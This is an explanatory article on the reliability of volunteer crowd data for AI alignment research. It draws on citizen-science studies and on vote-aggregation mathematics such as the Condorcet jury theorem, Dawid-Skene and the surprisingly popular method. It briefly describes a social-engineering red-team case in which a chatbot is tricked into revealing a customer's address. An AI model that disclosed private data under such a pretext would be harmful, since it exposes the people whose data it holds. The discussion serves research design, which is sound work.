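# Can volunteer crowds produce reliable data for AI alignment research?

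## What volunteers would make, and what makes it reliable

Citizen science is research in which members of the public collect, classify or analyse data, usually without pay or formal training in the subject. One of the best-known online projects, Galaxy Zoo, opened in July 2007 and asked visitors to sort photographs of galaxies by shape. Land, Slosar and colleagues (2008), in *Galaxy Zoo*, counted 85,276 participants and more than 36 million votes by the end of November 2007, or about 39 usable votes for each of 893,212 galaxies. The astronomers used a fairly simple method to turn the votes into a catalogue. They showed each picture to many people, added up the answers, and for their most careful work kept only the galaxies on which a large majority agreed.

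AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems behave as people intend, and how to find out when they do not. This requires a great deal of human judgement. A volunteer crowd, meaning a large, open group of unpaid people who mostly lack professional training in the subject, might be able to supply some of that judgement at a quality researchers can use. Volunteers could plausibly produce three kinds of data: records of attempts to make a model misbehave, short descriptions of the inputs that parts of a model respond to, and test questions with answers.

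### Three small examples

Organisations "red-team" an AI model by having people deliberately try to make it misbehave. Suppose a contributor tells a shop's chatbot that she is a courier who has lost her delivery sheet and asks for a customer's address, and the chatbot gives it to her. A reviewer compares the reply with a written rule against disclosing private information and marks the attempt as a success. The message, the reply and the verdict make up one item of red-team data. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses "judge" for whatever gives the verdict, which may be a person, a simple text search or another AI model. Researchers want to know what an expert applying the rule correctly would decide, but they usually have only the judge's verdict, which can be a poor substitute.

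Feature labels come from interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a model. While a language model processes a word, its internal activity at any one point is a long list of numbers, $h$. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that learns to rebuild this list from a few entries in a large dictionary: $\hat{h} = b + Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the dictionary's directions, called features, $z$ gives the strength of each one, and $b$ is a constant. Training rewards matching $\hat{h}$ closely to $h$ while keeping most of $z$ at or near zero. It doesn't give the features meanings, so somebody has to propose a meaning for each one.

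A volunteer might see twenty snippets of text that strongly activate one feature, notice "Tuesday", "by Friday" and "Monday morning" among them, and label the feature "days of the week". That label may be wrong. The feature might respond to deadlines, in which case "the end of the month" would activate it just as well. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) treat any such label as a hypothesis. They count the evidence as weak if the label rests only on selected examples that activate the feature, as moderate if it also predicts the feature's activation on unseen text, and as stronger if it holds up against near misses chosen to disprove it. AI models already write most labels. According to *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026), one automated system scales to millions of features,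 but the reliability of the results remains an open concern. Volunteers would therefore probably spend much of their time testing machine-written labels.

An evaluation item is a test question or task with the answer or rule for grading it. For example, an item might have a user say that Sydney is the capital of Australia and ask the model to confirm it. The model passes if it answers Canberra. The item is meant to test whether the model will agree with a false statement to please the user.

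### Consistent and wrong

Crowd data is reliable if another crowd, or the same people next month, would give the same result. It is valid if the result is true and measures what the researchers mean it to measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) describes random error as damaging reliability and systematic error as damaging validity. Extra votes help with random error but don't correct a mistake that most of the voters share.

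Any crowd would confirm the correct answer to the Canberra item, but a model that fails it may be flattering the user or may not know the capital. Distinguishing the two requires a companion question that asks for the capital neutrally. Chouldechova and colleagues give a more extreme example, a rule that counts a reply as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". Raters would agree about every reply, but the total would not measure safety.

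Galaxy Zoo is a real example. Spiral galaxies appear from Earth to wind clockwise or anticlockwise, and if the universe has no preferred direction, the two should be about equally common. Among the spirals on which more than 80% of votes agreed, Land and colleagues found 17,100 clockwise and 18,471 anticlockwise, a difference far too large for chance. They then put mirrored copies of some of the pictures on the site. If the anticlockwise excess were real, the mirrored pictures would have shown a clockwise excess. But anticlockwise still received more of the average vote, with 6.0% against 5.5% for clockwise on the unmirrored pictures and 5.9% against 5.6% on the mirrored ones. A follow-up, *On the nature and correction of the spurious S-wise spiral galaxy winding* (2016), concluded that the bias almost certainly came from the volunteers and not the galaxies, but left open whether perception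 or the website's design caused it.

The excess probably arose because anticlockwise spirals were slightly easier to recognise, so more of them cleared the 80% bar. Land and colleagues did not think the clear galaxies in their catalogue were mislabelled, since that would have taken about 35 strangers all pressing the same wrong button. When the team kept only galaxies that passed the bar both before and after mirroring, a smaller test sample gave 739 of each. The original catalogue was therefore reliable for the direction of a single clear galaxy but not for the overall ratio. Red-team data are similar. A confirmed disclosure of a customer's address is a real failure no matter who found it, but the share of attempts that succeed is much less reliable, because it depends on which attacks people thought of and which successes the judge recognised.

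Organisers often measure contributors by mixing in gold items, whose correct answers they already know. Gold items give some evidence of validity, provided that the known answers are right and the gold items resemble the others. Planet Hunters, whose volunteers look for the dip in a star's brightness as a planet crosses it, made gold items by adding artificial dips to real telescope recordings. For verdicts on chatbot replies, organisers could use replies that the policy's owners have already ruled on. Gold items are harder to make for feature labels because there is no known list of the true features in a real language model, though researchers can build artificial data with such a list.

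The other tool is an agreement statistic, usually kappa. Suppose two people read the same 100 chatbot replies and each flags ten as harmful. Only five of the flagged replies are the same, yet the two people give the same verdict on 90 of the 100. Two people who each flagged ten at random would agree on about 82. The raters beat chance by 8 points out of a possible 18, so kappa is 8/18, or about 0.44, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Raw agreement overstates reliability most when the base rate, the share of items that truly have the property, is very low or very high.

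Kappa corrects only for chance agreement. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation teams. Most of the interviewees who managed such teams tried to reach high agreement, partly because outsiders expect it, though several also said that high agreement does not imply correct answers. Low agreement is ambiguous too. Removing careless raters helps if they caused it, but unclear instructions, items that lack the necessary information, and questions whose answers depend on personal values also lower agreement, and removing raters does not fix those problems.

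### Who is in the crowd

Zhang, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, sort red-teamers by pay, expertise and relationship to the organiser into hired professionals, outsourced contractors, paid crowdworkers and unpaid volunteers. For judging data quality, it is more useful to sort people by what they could gain from bad work.

| Crowd | Usual motive | Usual skill | Reason to cheat |
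|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid volunteers | Interest in the subject, wish to help research | Untrained at the start, sometimes very practised later | Little, unless they want to distort the result |
| Paid online workers | Payment, often per task | General | Faster work earns more per hour |
| Prize-seeking competitors | Money and rank | Often high at the contest's own task | A flaw in the scoring can win a prize |
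| Volunteering professionals | Curiosity, reputation, credit on a publication | Trained in a relevant field | Credit for little effort |

Most AI studies have used paid workers, competitors or professionals. Few have used unpaid amateurs, the group best studied in citizen science. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) collected 38 human red-teaming exercises. They listed twelve as offering money or prizes, two as offering some other incentive, and the other 24 under neither heading. They listed only one exercise as drawing on the general public, compared with nine that used experts in a particular domain.

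The best evidence on why volunteers take part also comes from astronomy. In a separate *Galaxy Zoo* paper, Raddick, Bracey and colleagues (2013) analysed 10,992 survey responses, and nearly 40% of respondents said their main reason was to contribute to scientific research. Only about 6% of those invited in the main round replied, and keen volunteers probably replied more often than casual ones. We don't know whether people would volunteer as readily to work with chatbot transcripts as with pictures of galaxies.

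In *Volunteering Versus Work for Pay*, Mao, Kamar and colleagues (2013) gave the Planet Hunters task to paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and compared them with the project's volunteers. With suitable incentives, the paid workers were about as accurate as the volunteers and perhaps faster. Many said they had stopped because they worried about the quality of their work, which suggests they cared about more than the money. The study covers only one task, marking dips on a graph, which is very different from writing test questions. Still, it gives some reason to think that results from paid crowds can indicate what to expect from unpaid ones when the task is narrow and the organisers control for shirking.

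But paid crowds have changed since 2013. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 paid participants in July and August 2025 and looked for signs, such as pasted text, that a chatbot had written the answers. They suspected chatbot use by under 10% of participants on Prolific, a platform for recruiting research participants, and over 80% on Mechanical Turk. They couldn't confirm individual cases, but mistaken suspicions are unlikely to explain such a wide gap. Paid online workers evidently differ a lot between platforms, so a finding from one platform may not hold on another, let alone among volunteers.

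### Four questions to ask of a task

The type of crowd affects reliability, but the task probably matters more. Reliability depends mostly on whether checking a result takes less work than making it, whether contributors choose from a list or write freely, whether they make the same mistakes, and whether anyone gains by cheating.

Reliability is least of a problem when volunteers' work is easy to check. *Seven Primary Data Types in Citizen Science Determine Data Quality Requirements* (2021) gives the example of Foldit, a game in which players work out how proteins fold. Players' solutions are openly tested, so a bad one does no harm and data quality is hardly a concern. Red-teaming results are partly checkable in the same way. A researcher with access to the same model can resend a volunteer's message to check the reply, although models vary their replies and companies replace them. Deciding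 whether the reply breaks a rule still requires judgment. A feature label is easy to test if a computer can compare its predictions with the feature's activity on new text. Evaluation items vary enormously in how hard they are to check. Anyone can look up the capital of Australia, but a question from the edge of a specialist field may take an expert longer to check than it took to write.

Galaxy Zoo's volunteers answered by pressing one of six buttons, so their answers could be counted. Attack messages, feature labels and test questions are harder to tally because they are free text. Two people may write "days of the week" and "weekday names" and mean the same thing, or write two quite different attacks that both work. Harvey and colleagues note that agreement is not necessarily meaningful when annotators produce new material. One way around this is to have one group write and another choose.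 The choosers might mark which of ten new passages should activate the feature, or say whether the stated answer to a question is right. Galaxy Zoo's methods apply to the choosing, but they help much less with checking whether the writers covered the full range of possibilities.

Shared mistakes can start in perception, as with the spirals, or in an instruction that everybody misreads in the same way. They can also come from chatbots. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowds reported seeing AI-written responses, and about a third of those 44 had noticed suspiciously similar text from different workers. If thirty contributors paste in the same chatbot's answer, the organisers have something close to one opinion instead of thirty. In alignment research, the chatbot may also be closely related to the model under test, in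 which case its errors could end up in the answer key and the tested model would score points for repeating them.

How people might cheat depends on what they are rewarded for. Mao and colleagues tried three payment schemes and needed a separate safeguard for each. Workers paid per graph could have clicked straight through, so the site made them spend at least five seconds on each one. Workers paid per mark could have covered the graph in marks, so the site allowed no more than eight. Workers paid by the minute could have sat idle, so the task ended after three minutes of inactivity. In a red-teaming contest that pays for each success, competitors can win by getting replies that the judge accepts but that wouldn't do harm. Volunteers are unpaid, but a few might want to make one company's model look bad. Galaxy Zoo limited each person's influence by counting one vote per person per galaxy,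 which works only if participants cannot easily open many accounts.

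## The mathematics of combining many fallible judgements

Counting one vote per person, as Galaxy Zoo did, has a mathematical justification that the French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and an odd number $n$ of people vote on it. Each person votes correctly with probability $p$, and one person's mistake makes nobody else's mistake more or less likely. The majority is then correct with probability

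$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

Condorcet's jury theorem states that if voters make independent errors and do better than chance, so that $p$ is above one half, $P_n$ rises as the group grows and approaches 1. As with tosses of a biased coin, the share of correct votes in a large group settles close to $p$, so if $p$ is above one half, a majority of the votes will almost certainly be correct. If $p$ is below one half, a larger group is more likely to be wrong than a smaller one.

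Take three raters who are each wrong 13% of the time. That is roughly the error rate that Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, measured among paid workers marking which pictures contained a named thing. The majority is wrong if exactly two raters err, which can happen in three ways, or if all three do:

$$3(0.13)^2(0.87) + (0.13)^3 = 0.0441 + 0.0022 \approx 4.6\%.$$

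The figure falls to 1.8% with five raters and 0.3% with nine. On these numbers, a few amateurs look like an excellent substitute for an expert.

### Why rare properties are hard

An error rate of 4.6% is low enough for many purposes, but it can still produce a nearly useless list of positives. Suppose a project has 10,000 chatbot replies, of which 1% are truly harmful, and its raters err 13% of the time on harmful and harmless replies alike. A single rater says "yes, harmful" to 87 of the 100 harmful replies and also to 1,287 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a reply with one "yes" is really harmful:

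$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{yes}) = \frac{0.01 \times 0.87}{0.01 \times 0.87 + 0.99 \times 0.13} \approx 6\%.$$

The same sum works for three raters if the error rate of the group replaces the error rate of the individual.

| Rule for flagging a reply | Harmful replies flagged (of 100) | Harmless replies flagged (of 9,900) | Chance that a flagged reply is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater says yes | 87 | 1,287 | 6% |
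| At least two of three say yes | 95 | 458 | 17% |
| All three say yes | 66 | 22 | 75% |

Before anyone votes, the odds that a reply is harmful are 1 to 99. Each "yes" multiplies them by 0.87/0.13, or about 6.7, and each "no" divides them by the same number. A two-to-one split in favour of "yes" therefore gives the same chance of harm as a single "yes", about 6%. The 17% in the table is an average over those split votes and the unanimous ones, which are far more reliable. To be 95% sure, a project would need four more yeses than noes. Requiring unanimity helps a lot, but it misses about a third of the harmful replies.

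Rater errors also distort estimates of the overall failure rate. A majority vote of three raters flags about 5.5% of the replies when the true rate is 1%. If another model had a true rate of 2%, the same raters would flag about 6.4% of its replies, so twice the failure rate would look like a small change. An organiser who knows the raters' error rates can correct for this, but small mistakes in those error rates can then greatly change the corrected estimate.

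Rarity is a particular problem for feature labels, because most text doesn't contain a given feature, such as a weekday, a legal citation or Portuguese. Red-team data from a contest may have a much higher base rate, because everyone is trying to cause a failure. One remedy for rarity is to raise the base rate before anyone votes, by screening replies automatically. If 20% of the replies that pass the screen are harmful, a "yes" from a majority of three voters is right about 84% of the time, but the project loses any harmful replies the screen missed.

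Another remedy is to find raters who seldom raise false alarms. Imagine that 1% of replies are harmful and a rater catches 87% of those. If she also wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies, only 15% of the replies she flags are harmful, but if she wrongly flags 1%, the figure rises to 47%. A single accuracy score hides this difference, so it's worth measuring false alarms and missed harmful replies separately.

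### Scoring raters without an answer key

Raters also differ in accuracy. Suppose a practised volunteer errs 5% of the time and two beginners err 30% of the time. The majority of the three is wrong about 11% of the time, so the project would do better to ask the practised volunteer alone. If the organisers knew everyone's error rates, they could weight the votes. When both answers are equally common, the best weight for a rater with error rate $e$ is $\log\frac{1-e}{e}$. This gives the practised volunteer a weight of 2.9 and each beginner 0.8, so the two beginners together cannot outvote her.

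Usually nobody knows the error rates. Dawid and Skene (1979) addressed this problem in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, using the example of patient records, where doctors' notes contain mistakes and the patient's true answer is often unavailable. They estimated the true answers and the error rates together.

Their model gives each rater a confusion matrix, a table with one row for each true category and one column for each answer. The entry $\theta_{j,k,l}$ is the probability that rater $j$ gives answer $l$ when the truth is $k$. A perfect rater has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. If $\pi_k$ is the base rate of category $k$, and rater $j$ gave item $i$ the answer $y_{ij}$, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the item's true category $z_i$ is $k$:

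$$P(z_i = k \mid \text{answers}) \propto \pi_k \prod_j \theta_{j,k,y_{ij}}.$$

In *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, Passonneau and Carpenter (2014) work through an example with two unnamed categories, which could be called "harmful" and "harmless", with base rates of 20% and 80%. Two raters label an item harmful and one labels it harmless.

| Rater | Says harmful when it is | Says harmful when it isn't | This rater's answer |
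|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.40 | harmful |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.30 | harmful |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.20 | harmless |

For "harmful" the product is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975. For "harmless" it is 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768. Scaling the two to add up to 1 gives an 11% chance that the reply is harmful, although the majority said it was. Raters 1 and 2 raise so many false alarms that their votes only just cancel the low base rate, so the result depends almost entirely on the better rater's vote of "harmless".

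A rater who says "harmful" 90% of the time regardless of the truth has two identical rows, so her vote multiplies both products by the same number and leaves their ratio unchanged. This removes the influence of careless raters without anyone having to ban them. A rater who is reliably wrong is still useful, because the model counts her "harmful" as evidence that the item is not harmful.

To fill in the matrices without an answer key, the method goes round a loop:

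1. Guess the true answer for every item, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat those guesses as the truth, and calculate each rater's confusion matrix and the base rates.
3. Use the matrices and base rates to recalculate the probability of each answer for every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

A small example shows how the loop can overturn a majority. Five volunteers judge whether eight replies are harmful. To simplify the arithmetic, we give each volunteer a single accuracy instead of a full matrix. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) calls this the one-coin model. We also fix the base rate at one half.

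| Reply | A | B | C | D | E | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | no | no | yes | no | no | no |
| 3 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 4 | no | no | no | yes | no | no |
| 5 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 6 | no | no | no | no | yes | no |
| 7 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 8 | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |

A and B match the majority on seven of the eight replies, and C, D and E match it on six. Treating these scores as accuracy gives odds of 7 to 1 that a vote by A or B is correct, and 3 to 1 for a vote by C, D or E. On reply 8, A and B vote yes and the other three vote no, so the odds in favour of "yes" are 7 × 7 = 49 to 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, a probability of 64%.

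In the second round, reply 8 counts mostly in favour of A and B, so their estimated accuracy rises to about 95%, while that of C, D and E drops to about 67%. The probability of "yes" on reply 8 then rises to 98%.

Eight replies are far too few to justify that much confidence. C, D and E lost most of their influence because each dissented twice, and further rounds would push A and B towards perfect scores. Passonneau and Carpenter reduce this effect by adding a small fraction to every count. In a real project, researchers would also want many more answers from each person before trusting the weights.

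A deeper difficulty is that the table has other explanations. A and B might agree because they are both careful, or because B copies A, and the loop would reward them equally either way. The same answers would also fit if everybody were usually wrong, with every "yes" meaning "no" and the matrices reversed. *Data coding and diagnostic accuracy models*, a chapter in the manual for the statistical programming language Stan, deals with the reversal by building in a starting assumption that raters do better than chance. This is Condorcet's first condition, and the votes alone cannot confirm it.

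Gold items fix the truth for some rows of the table, so the loop doesn't rely on agreement alone. But the organisers have to choose them deliberately. A random hundred items from a pool with a 1% base rate would contain about one harmful reply, too few to measure who misses them. False alarms also take many items to measure. A rater who wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies will still label all twenty harmless gold items correctly about 36% of the time.

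### When most people make the same mistake

Condorcet's second condition, independence, is harder to satisfy. For example, people often say that Reno, Nevada, is east of Los Angeles because most of Nevada is east of most of California, but Reno is about 86 miles to the west. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020) use this example in *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* and suppose that 70% of people get it wrong.

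If each rater falls for such a trap with probability 0.7, the majority of three is wrong with probability

$$3(0.7)^2(0.3) + (0.7)^3 = 0.441 + 0.343 \approx 78\%.$$

The majority of fifteen people is wrong about 95% of the time. Even if they have never met and vote in secret, they make the same mistake because they know the same map.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls such influences common causes. They include shared evidence, concepts and conditions such as noise or heat. The independence condition can still hold if we look only at cases where the common causes are the same, for instance only at questions with this kind of misleading map. Within that group, knowing that one person erred doesn't help predict whether another did. But people do worse than chance on these questions, so the competence condition fails. According to the encyclopedia, the two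 conditions almost never hold together for realistic problems.

A later theorem by the philosophers Dietrich and Spiekermann weakens the competence condition, requiring only that people be competent more often than not across the circumstances they might face. Bigger groups still do better overall, but their accuracy levels off at the probability that the shared circumstances point towards the truth, plus half the probability that they point neither way.

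When some items are easy and others are traps, the ceiling can be low, and the average error rate predicts it poorly. Suppose one item in ten is a trap that fools each rater with probability 0.7, and raters err on about 6.7% of the rest. Their average error rate is still 13%.

| Number of raters | Majority wrong, all errors independent | Majority wrong, one item in ten a trap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 13% |
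| 3 | 4.6% | 9.0% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 8.6% |
| 15 | 0.02% | 9.5% |

In the right-hand column, going from five raters to fifteen makes the majority vote slightly less accurate. The extra votes remove the few remaining errors on easy items but make the majority more likely to choose the wrong answer on each trap. In this mixture, the majority is most accurate with around five raters, and its error rate then rises slowly towards 10%. An organiser who knew only that individual raters err 13% of the time could not tell which column applied.

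Dawid and Skene's method does not solve this. In the model, as *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) describes it, a rater's answer depends on an item only through its true category, and raters' errors are independent once that category is fixed. The model therefore cannot represent a harmless reply that looks harmful to nearly everyone. Passonneau and Carpenter mention a real case in which annotators marking names in a text collection tended to miss the same hard-to-recognise ones.

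Weighting people by their agreement with the majority can then favour the less accurate ones. Take 100 items from the mixture above and score two more people against the majority of fifteen ordinary raters. One is an expert who gets every item right, so she agrees with the majority on the 90 easy items but almost never on the traps, and scores about 90.5. The other gets the usual 6.7% of easy items wrong, along with every trap. He agrees with the majority on about 84 easy items and 9.5 traps, and scores about 93.5. His accuracy is 84% and hers is 100%, yet a project that weighted by agreement would give him more influence, and one that removed low scorers would remove her first.

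Gold items would rank her above him again, but only narrowly if they were all easy, since he gets about 93% of the easy ones right and would look like an ordinary rater. Ten gold traps would separate them much more sharply, because she would get all ten right and he would get none. But a trap can be used as a gold item only if someone has already recognised it, and an organiser who picks gold items because experts and volunteers agree on them will include hardly any traps.

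Errors can also cluster in part of the crowd. *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale* describes a study by Burnap and colleagues in which people judged engineering designs. The study found groups of consistently wrong evaluators alongside a group of experts. A method that relies only on agreement can wrongly rate such a group as expert. The paper's own results suggest that showing people the current consensus before they answer can lower the quality of the crowd's judgement, so a project that needs independent errors should hide the consensus until people have answered.

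### The surprisingly popular answer

One way to handle traps is to ask people for more than a vote. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) ask each person for an answer and a prediction of how many others will give that answer. They then choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

In the Reno example, suppose the 30% who know the truth also know that it is obscure, and on average expect only 15% of people to agree. The 70% who are mistaken expect 90% of people to agree with them and 10% to answer "west". The average prediction for "west" is 0.3 × 15% + 0.7 × 10% = 11.5%. Its actual share is 30%, so "west" is surprisingly popular and the method selects it.

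Asking people how confident they are would not do the same job. Prelec and colleagues prove that no method using only votes and confidence can always find the right answer, even with unlimited numbers of perfectly rational voters. They show why with two questions that have opposite answers but produce identical data in their model: whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (it isn't) and whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (it is). For each question, two thirds of people say yes, the yes voters are 67% confident, and the no voters are 83% confident.

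Voters' predictions of the vote distinguish the two cases. For Philadelphia, two thirds wrongly say yes, and about 95% would say yes if that were the right answer. Ideal voters know both figures but not which one applies, so they predict something in between. Their average prediction is 81%, so the actual yes vote of 67% is lower than predicted. For Columbia, two thirds correctly say yes, and only one sixth would say yes if the answer were no. The average prediction is about 42%, so the yes vote is higher than predicted. The general proof has the same structure. More people vote for an answer when it is true than would if it were false, and every prediction lies between those two shares, so on average people underestimate the vote for the true answer.

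The proof assumes that voters share the same background knowledge, know how the vote would split under each possible answer, and reason correctly from their own private evidence. It also assumes that each person's evidence is independent of everyone else's, given the true answer, and that the crowd is infinitely large. Some departures from these assumptions do little damage. For example, people who find the prediction too difficult tend to say 50:50, which moves the result closer to an ordinary majority vote.

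Other departures make the method fail. It cannot supply evidence that nobody has. It also fails if the people who know better don't realise that they are in the minority. Suppose the 30% who know where Reno is expect 80% of people to agree with them. The average prediction for "west" becomes 31%, just above the actual 30%, so the method picks "east".

Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 questions, with students, dermatologists, art professionals and paid online workers. It made 21% fewer errors than majority voting overall. The reduction was 48% on questions about US state capitals, where the best-known city, like Philadelphia, is often not the capital. It was 14% on general knowledge questions answered by Mechanical Turk workers, who mostly predicted splits between 40% and 60% and so gave the method little information.

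Rutchick and colleagues then tried the method on future events, whose outcomes nobody can know in advance. Students' picks for American football games were right 51.4% of the time under the new method and 53.9% under a plain majority. Online workers' forecasts for 110 US election races were almost equally accurate under the two methods, with 88 correct against 87. Among the top scorers on a knowledge test, the new method had a small advantage in both studies, 60.2% against 59.0% for football and 82.7% against 79.6% for elections. That fits the theory reasonably well, since the method needs informed people who know what others are likely to think. However, the differences are only a few games or races.

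The method also does not necessarily work as well with AI raters. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) applied it to the answers of several language models and found that it did worse than a majority vote.

In alignment work, the method is probably most promising for factual questions that only a minority of volunteers can answer. For example, a chatbot reply might seem to give dangerous chemical instructions but contain an error that makes them useless. Volunteers who know some chemistry would see the error and expect most people to miss it. A project could ask volunteers to predict other people's answers only where the vote is split, since the extra question takes time. Relying on the method would be unwise where volunteers have a stake in the result, because anyone can help a favoured answer by predicting that few people will choose it.

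### Contributions that have no correct answer to vote on

All these methods need a fixed set of answers, one of which is correct, but some judgements have no correct answer. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that when people choose which of two chatbot replies they prefer, there is typically no true label, since people may legitimately differ. The paper proposes monitoring these raters by checking whether they make the same choice when shown the same two replies again. Someone who answers at random will do so only half the time. This catches careless raters, but not those who always make the same mistake.

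Free-text answers are harder to combine by vote because so many different answers are possible. *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) argues that majority voting works with few options but breaks down with many, because the votes scatter. Two people choosing at random among 100 diagnoses agree only 1% of the time. Scatter matters less if people know something about the question. If 40% of a large crowd name the right diagnosis and the others spread their votes over the remaining 99, the right one comes first by a wide margin, though without a majority.

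Attacks and test questions are another matter, because there is no single right attack for the crowd to agree on. Suppose 100 volunteers try to get a customer's address out of a shop's chatbot, and each has a 2% chance of finding a message that works. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is

$$1 - (0.98)^{100} \approx 87\%.$$

If the same volunteers voted on whether the chatbot gives out addresses, each going by their own experience, about 98 of the hundred would say no, but one confirmed success is enough to prove them wrong. Independence still matters, though for a different reason than in voting. If the volunteers draw on the same list and try only twenty different messages between them, the chance of at least one success falls to about 33%.

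Since averaging doesn't help, someone has to check each contribution, which brings back the problem of rare properties. Suppose volunteers submit 1,000 attacks, of which 20 work, and one reviewer with a 13% error rate looks at each. The reviewer accepts about 17 of the good ones and 127 of the bad ones, so only 12% of the accepted attacks work. Three reviewers voting by majority would raise that to about 30%. Test questions are harder to check, because the reviewer should work out the answer without seeing the author's, and a question with a trap may mislead both the author and the reviewers.

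Volunteers can sensibly screen the attacks first, so that experts review only the accepted ones. In this example, an expert would examine about 145 attacks instead of 1,000, but would miss the two or three working attacks that the first reviewer had rejected.

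## Studies that compare volunteers with experts

Calculations like these depend on how often people actually make mistakes. Most measurements of volunteers' accuracy come from ecology, where amateurs have counted birds and recorded the weather for more than a century. In a typical comparison, a volunteer and a professional record the same thing, such as the species of a tree, and researchers treat the professional's answer as correct.

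### What the reviews conclude

*Assessing data quality in citizen science* (Kosmala, Wiggins and colleagues, 2016) reviewed ecological and environmental projects and concluded that volunteers' data can be as accurate as professionals', and sometimes more accurate. Volunteers typically identified 70% to 95% of species correctly, depending on their experience and the difficulty of the task. Successful projects usually combined several safeguards, such as trial runs, training, expert checks and repeated judgements of the same item. Kosmala and colleagues therefore want scientists to judge each dataset by its design rather than assume it is poor because volunteers made it.

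Aceves-Bueno, Adeleye and colleagues (2017) were more cautious in *The Accuracy of Citizen Science Data*. They started from 16 known studies and followed citations until they found no new ones. This gave them 63 studies published before 2014, with 1,363 comparisons between volunteers' data and reference data, usually from professionals. They then set a minimum standard for each of the main ways of comparing the two.

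| Way of comparing | Minimum standard | Comparisons that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | At least 80% | 55% of 525 |
| Test for a difference | No statistically significant difference | 62% of 528 |
| Correlation | At least 0.5 | 51% of 81 |

Aceves-Bueno and colleagues call these standards relatively low. Percentage agreement includes agreement by chance, so the 55% is probably too high. The 62% is hard to interpret because a study with few volunteers can easily miss a real difference. Yet 73% of the 63 abstracts described the volunteers' data favourably, and 13% described it unfavourably.

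The two reviews differ in tone mainly because they assess different things. Kosmala and colleagues ask what a well-designed project can achieve, whereas Aceves-Bueno and colleagues count every comparison, including those for tasks that volunteers did badly. If a project's volunteers record ten things and do six of them well, its organisers can honestly publish a favourable paper about the six, and a reviewer can cite the project as a success, but it would score 60% in a count of all ten comparisons.

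Both conclusions can therefore be true. Someone planning a new project should probably expect volunteers to do some of its tasks well and others badly, and should find out which before relying on the data. The count is also weak evidence about very large online projects, since only two of the studies involved more than 1,000 people.

### Common and rare animals

In Snapshot Serengeti, more than 28,000 volunteers identified animals in photographs from automatic cameras in a Tanzanian national park. They followed a short tutorial but had no formal training and took no entrance test. About 27 people classified each picture, choosing from 48 species and groups, and the project used the most common choice.

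Swanson, Kosmala and colleagues (2016) compared Snapshot Serengeti volunteers' combined answers with experts' answers for 3,829 randomly chosen images in *A generalized approach for producing, quantifying, and validating citizen science data*. The combined answers were right for 97.9% of the images, compared with roughly 85% for a single volunteer. Swanson and Kosmala also worked on the favourable review, so its prominent use of Snapshot Serengeti is not independent support.

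The remaining errors varied widely by species. Accuracy was 100% for giraffes and hippopotamuses, but 70% for jackals and 50% for aardwolves, which are small, little-known relatives of the hyena. Volunteers easily identified some striking animals, such as porcupines, even when they were rare. Among the other species, volunteers missed the rare ones more often and more often reported them when they weren't there.

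Overall accuracy rose from about 90% with five volunteers per image to about 95% with ten, but more votes did not always help. When the crowd reported a civet, a genet or a striped hyena, all extremely rare in the photographs, it was often wrong even after 30 people had voted. Volunteers making the same mistakes, combined with the animals' rarity, would produce this pattern. Somebody studying civets would learn very little from the overall figure of 97.9%, and a safety team looking for one rare kind of chatbot failure would have much the same problem. Votes tended to be more scattered where the crowd was wrong, so a project can send images with scattered votes to an expert.

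The crowd did slightly better than individual experts, who were right 96.6% of the time, but this compares one expert with about 27 volunteers. Much of the experts' error came from tiredness and wrong clicks. Voting easily removes such errors, so a vote among several experts would probably have done better still. The accuracy figures for both the crowd and the experts may also be a little high. Two of the researchers settled the cases in which an expert disagreed with the crowd, but they usually had no reason to recheck a case in which both made the same mistake.

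### Learning to identify birds by ear

Volunteers can't vote on an observation when the event ends before anyone else can judge it. In a bird survey in Salt Lake City, one observer stood at a fixed point for six minutes and identified every bird seen or heard. Farr, Ngo and Olsen (2023), in *Evaluating Data Quality and Changes in Species Identification*, tested 49 volunteers before and after a nine-week course of online lessons, quizzes and at least four outdoor practice sessions. The share of birds they could identify by sound rose from 42.6% to 72.7%.

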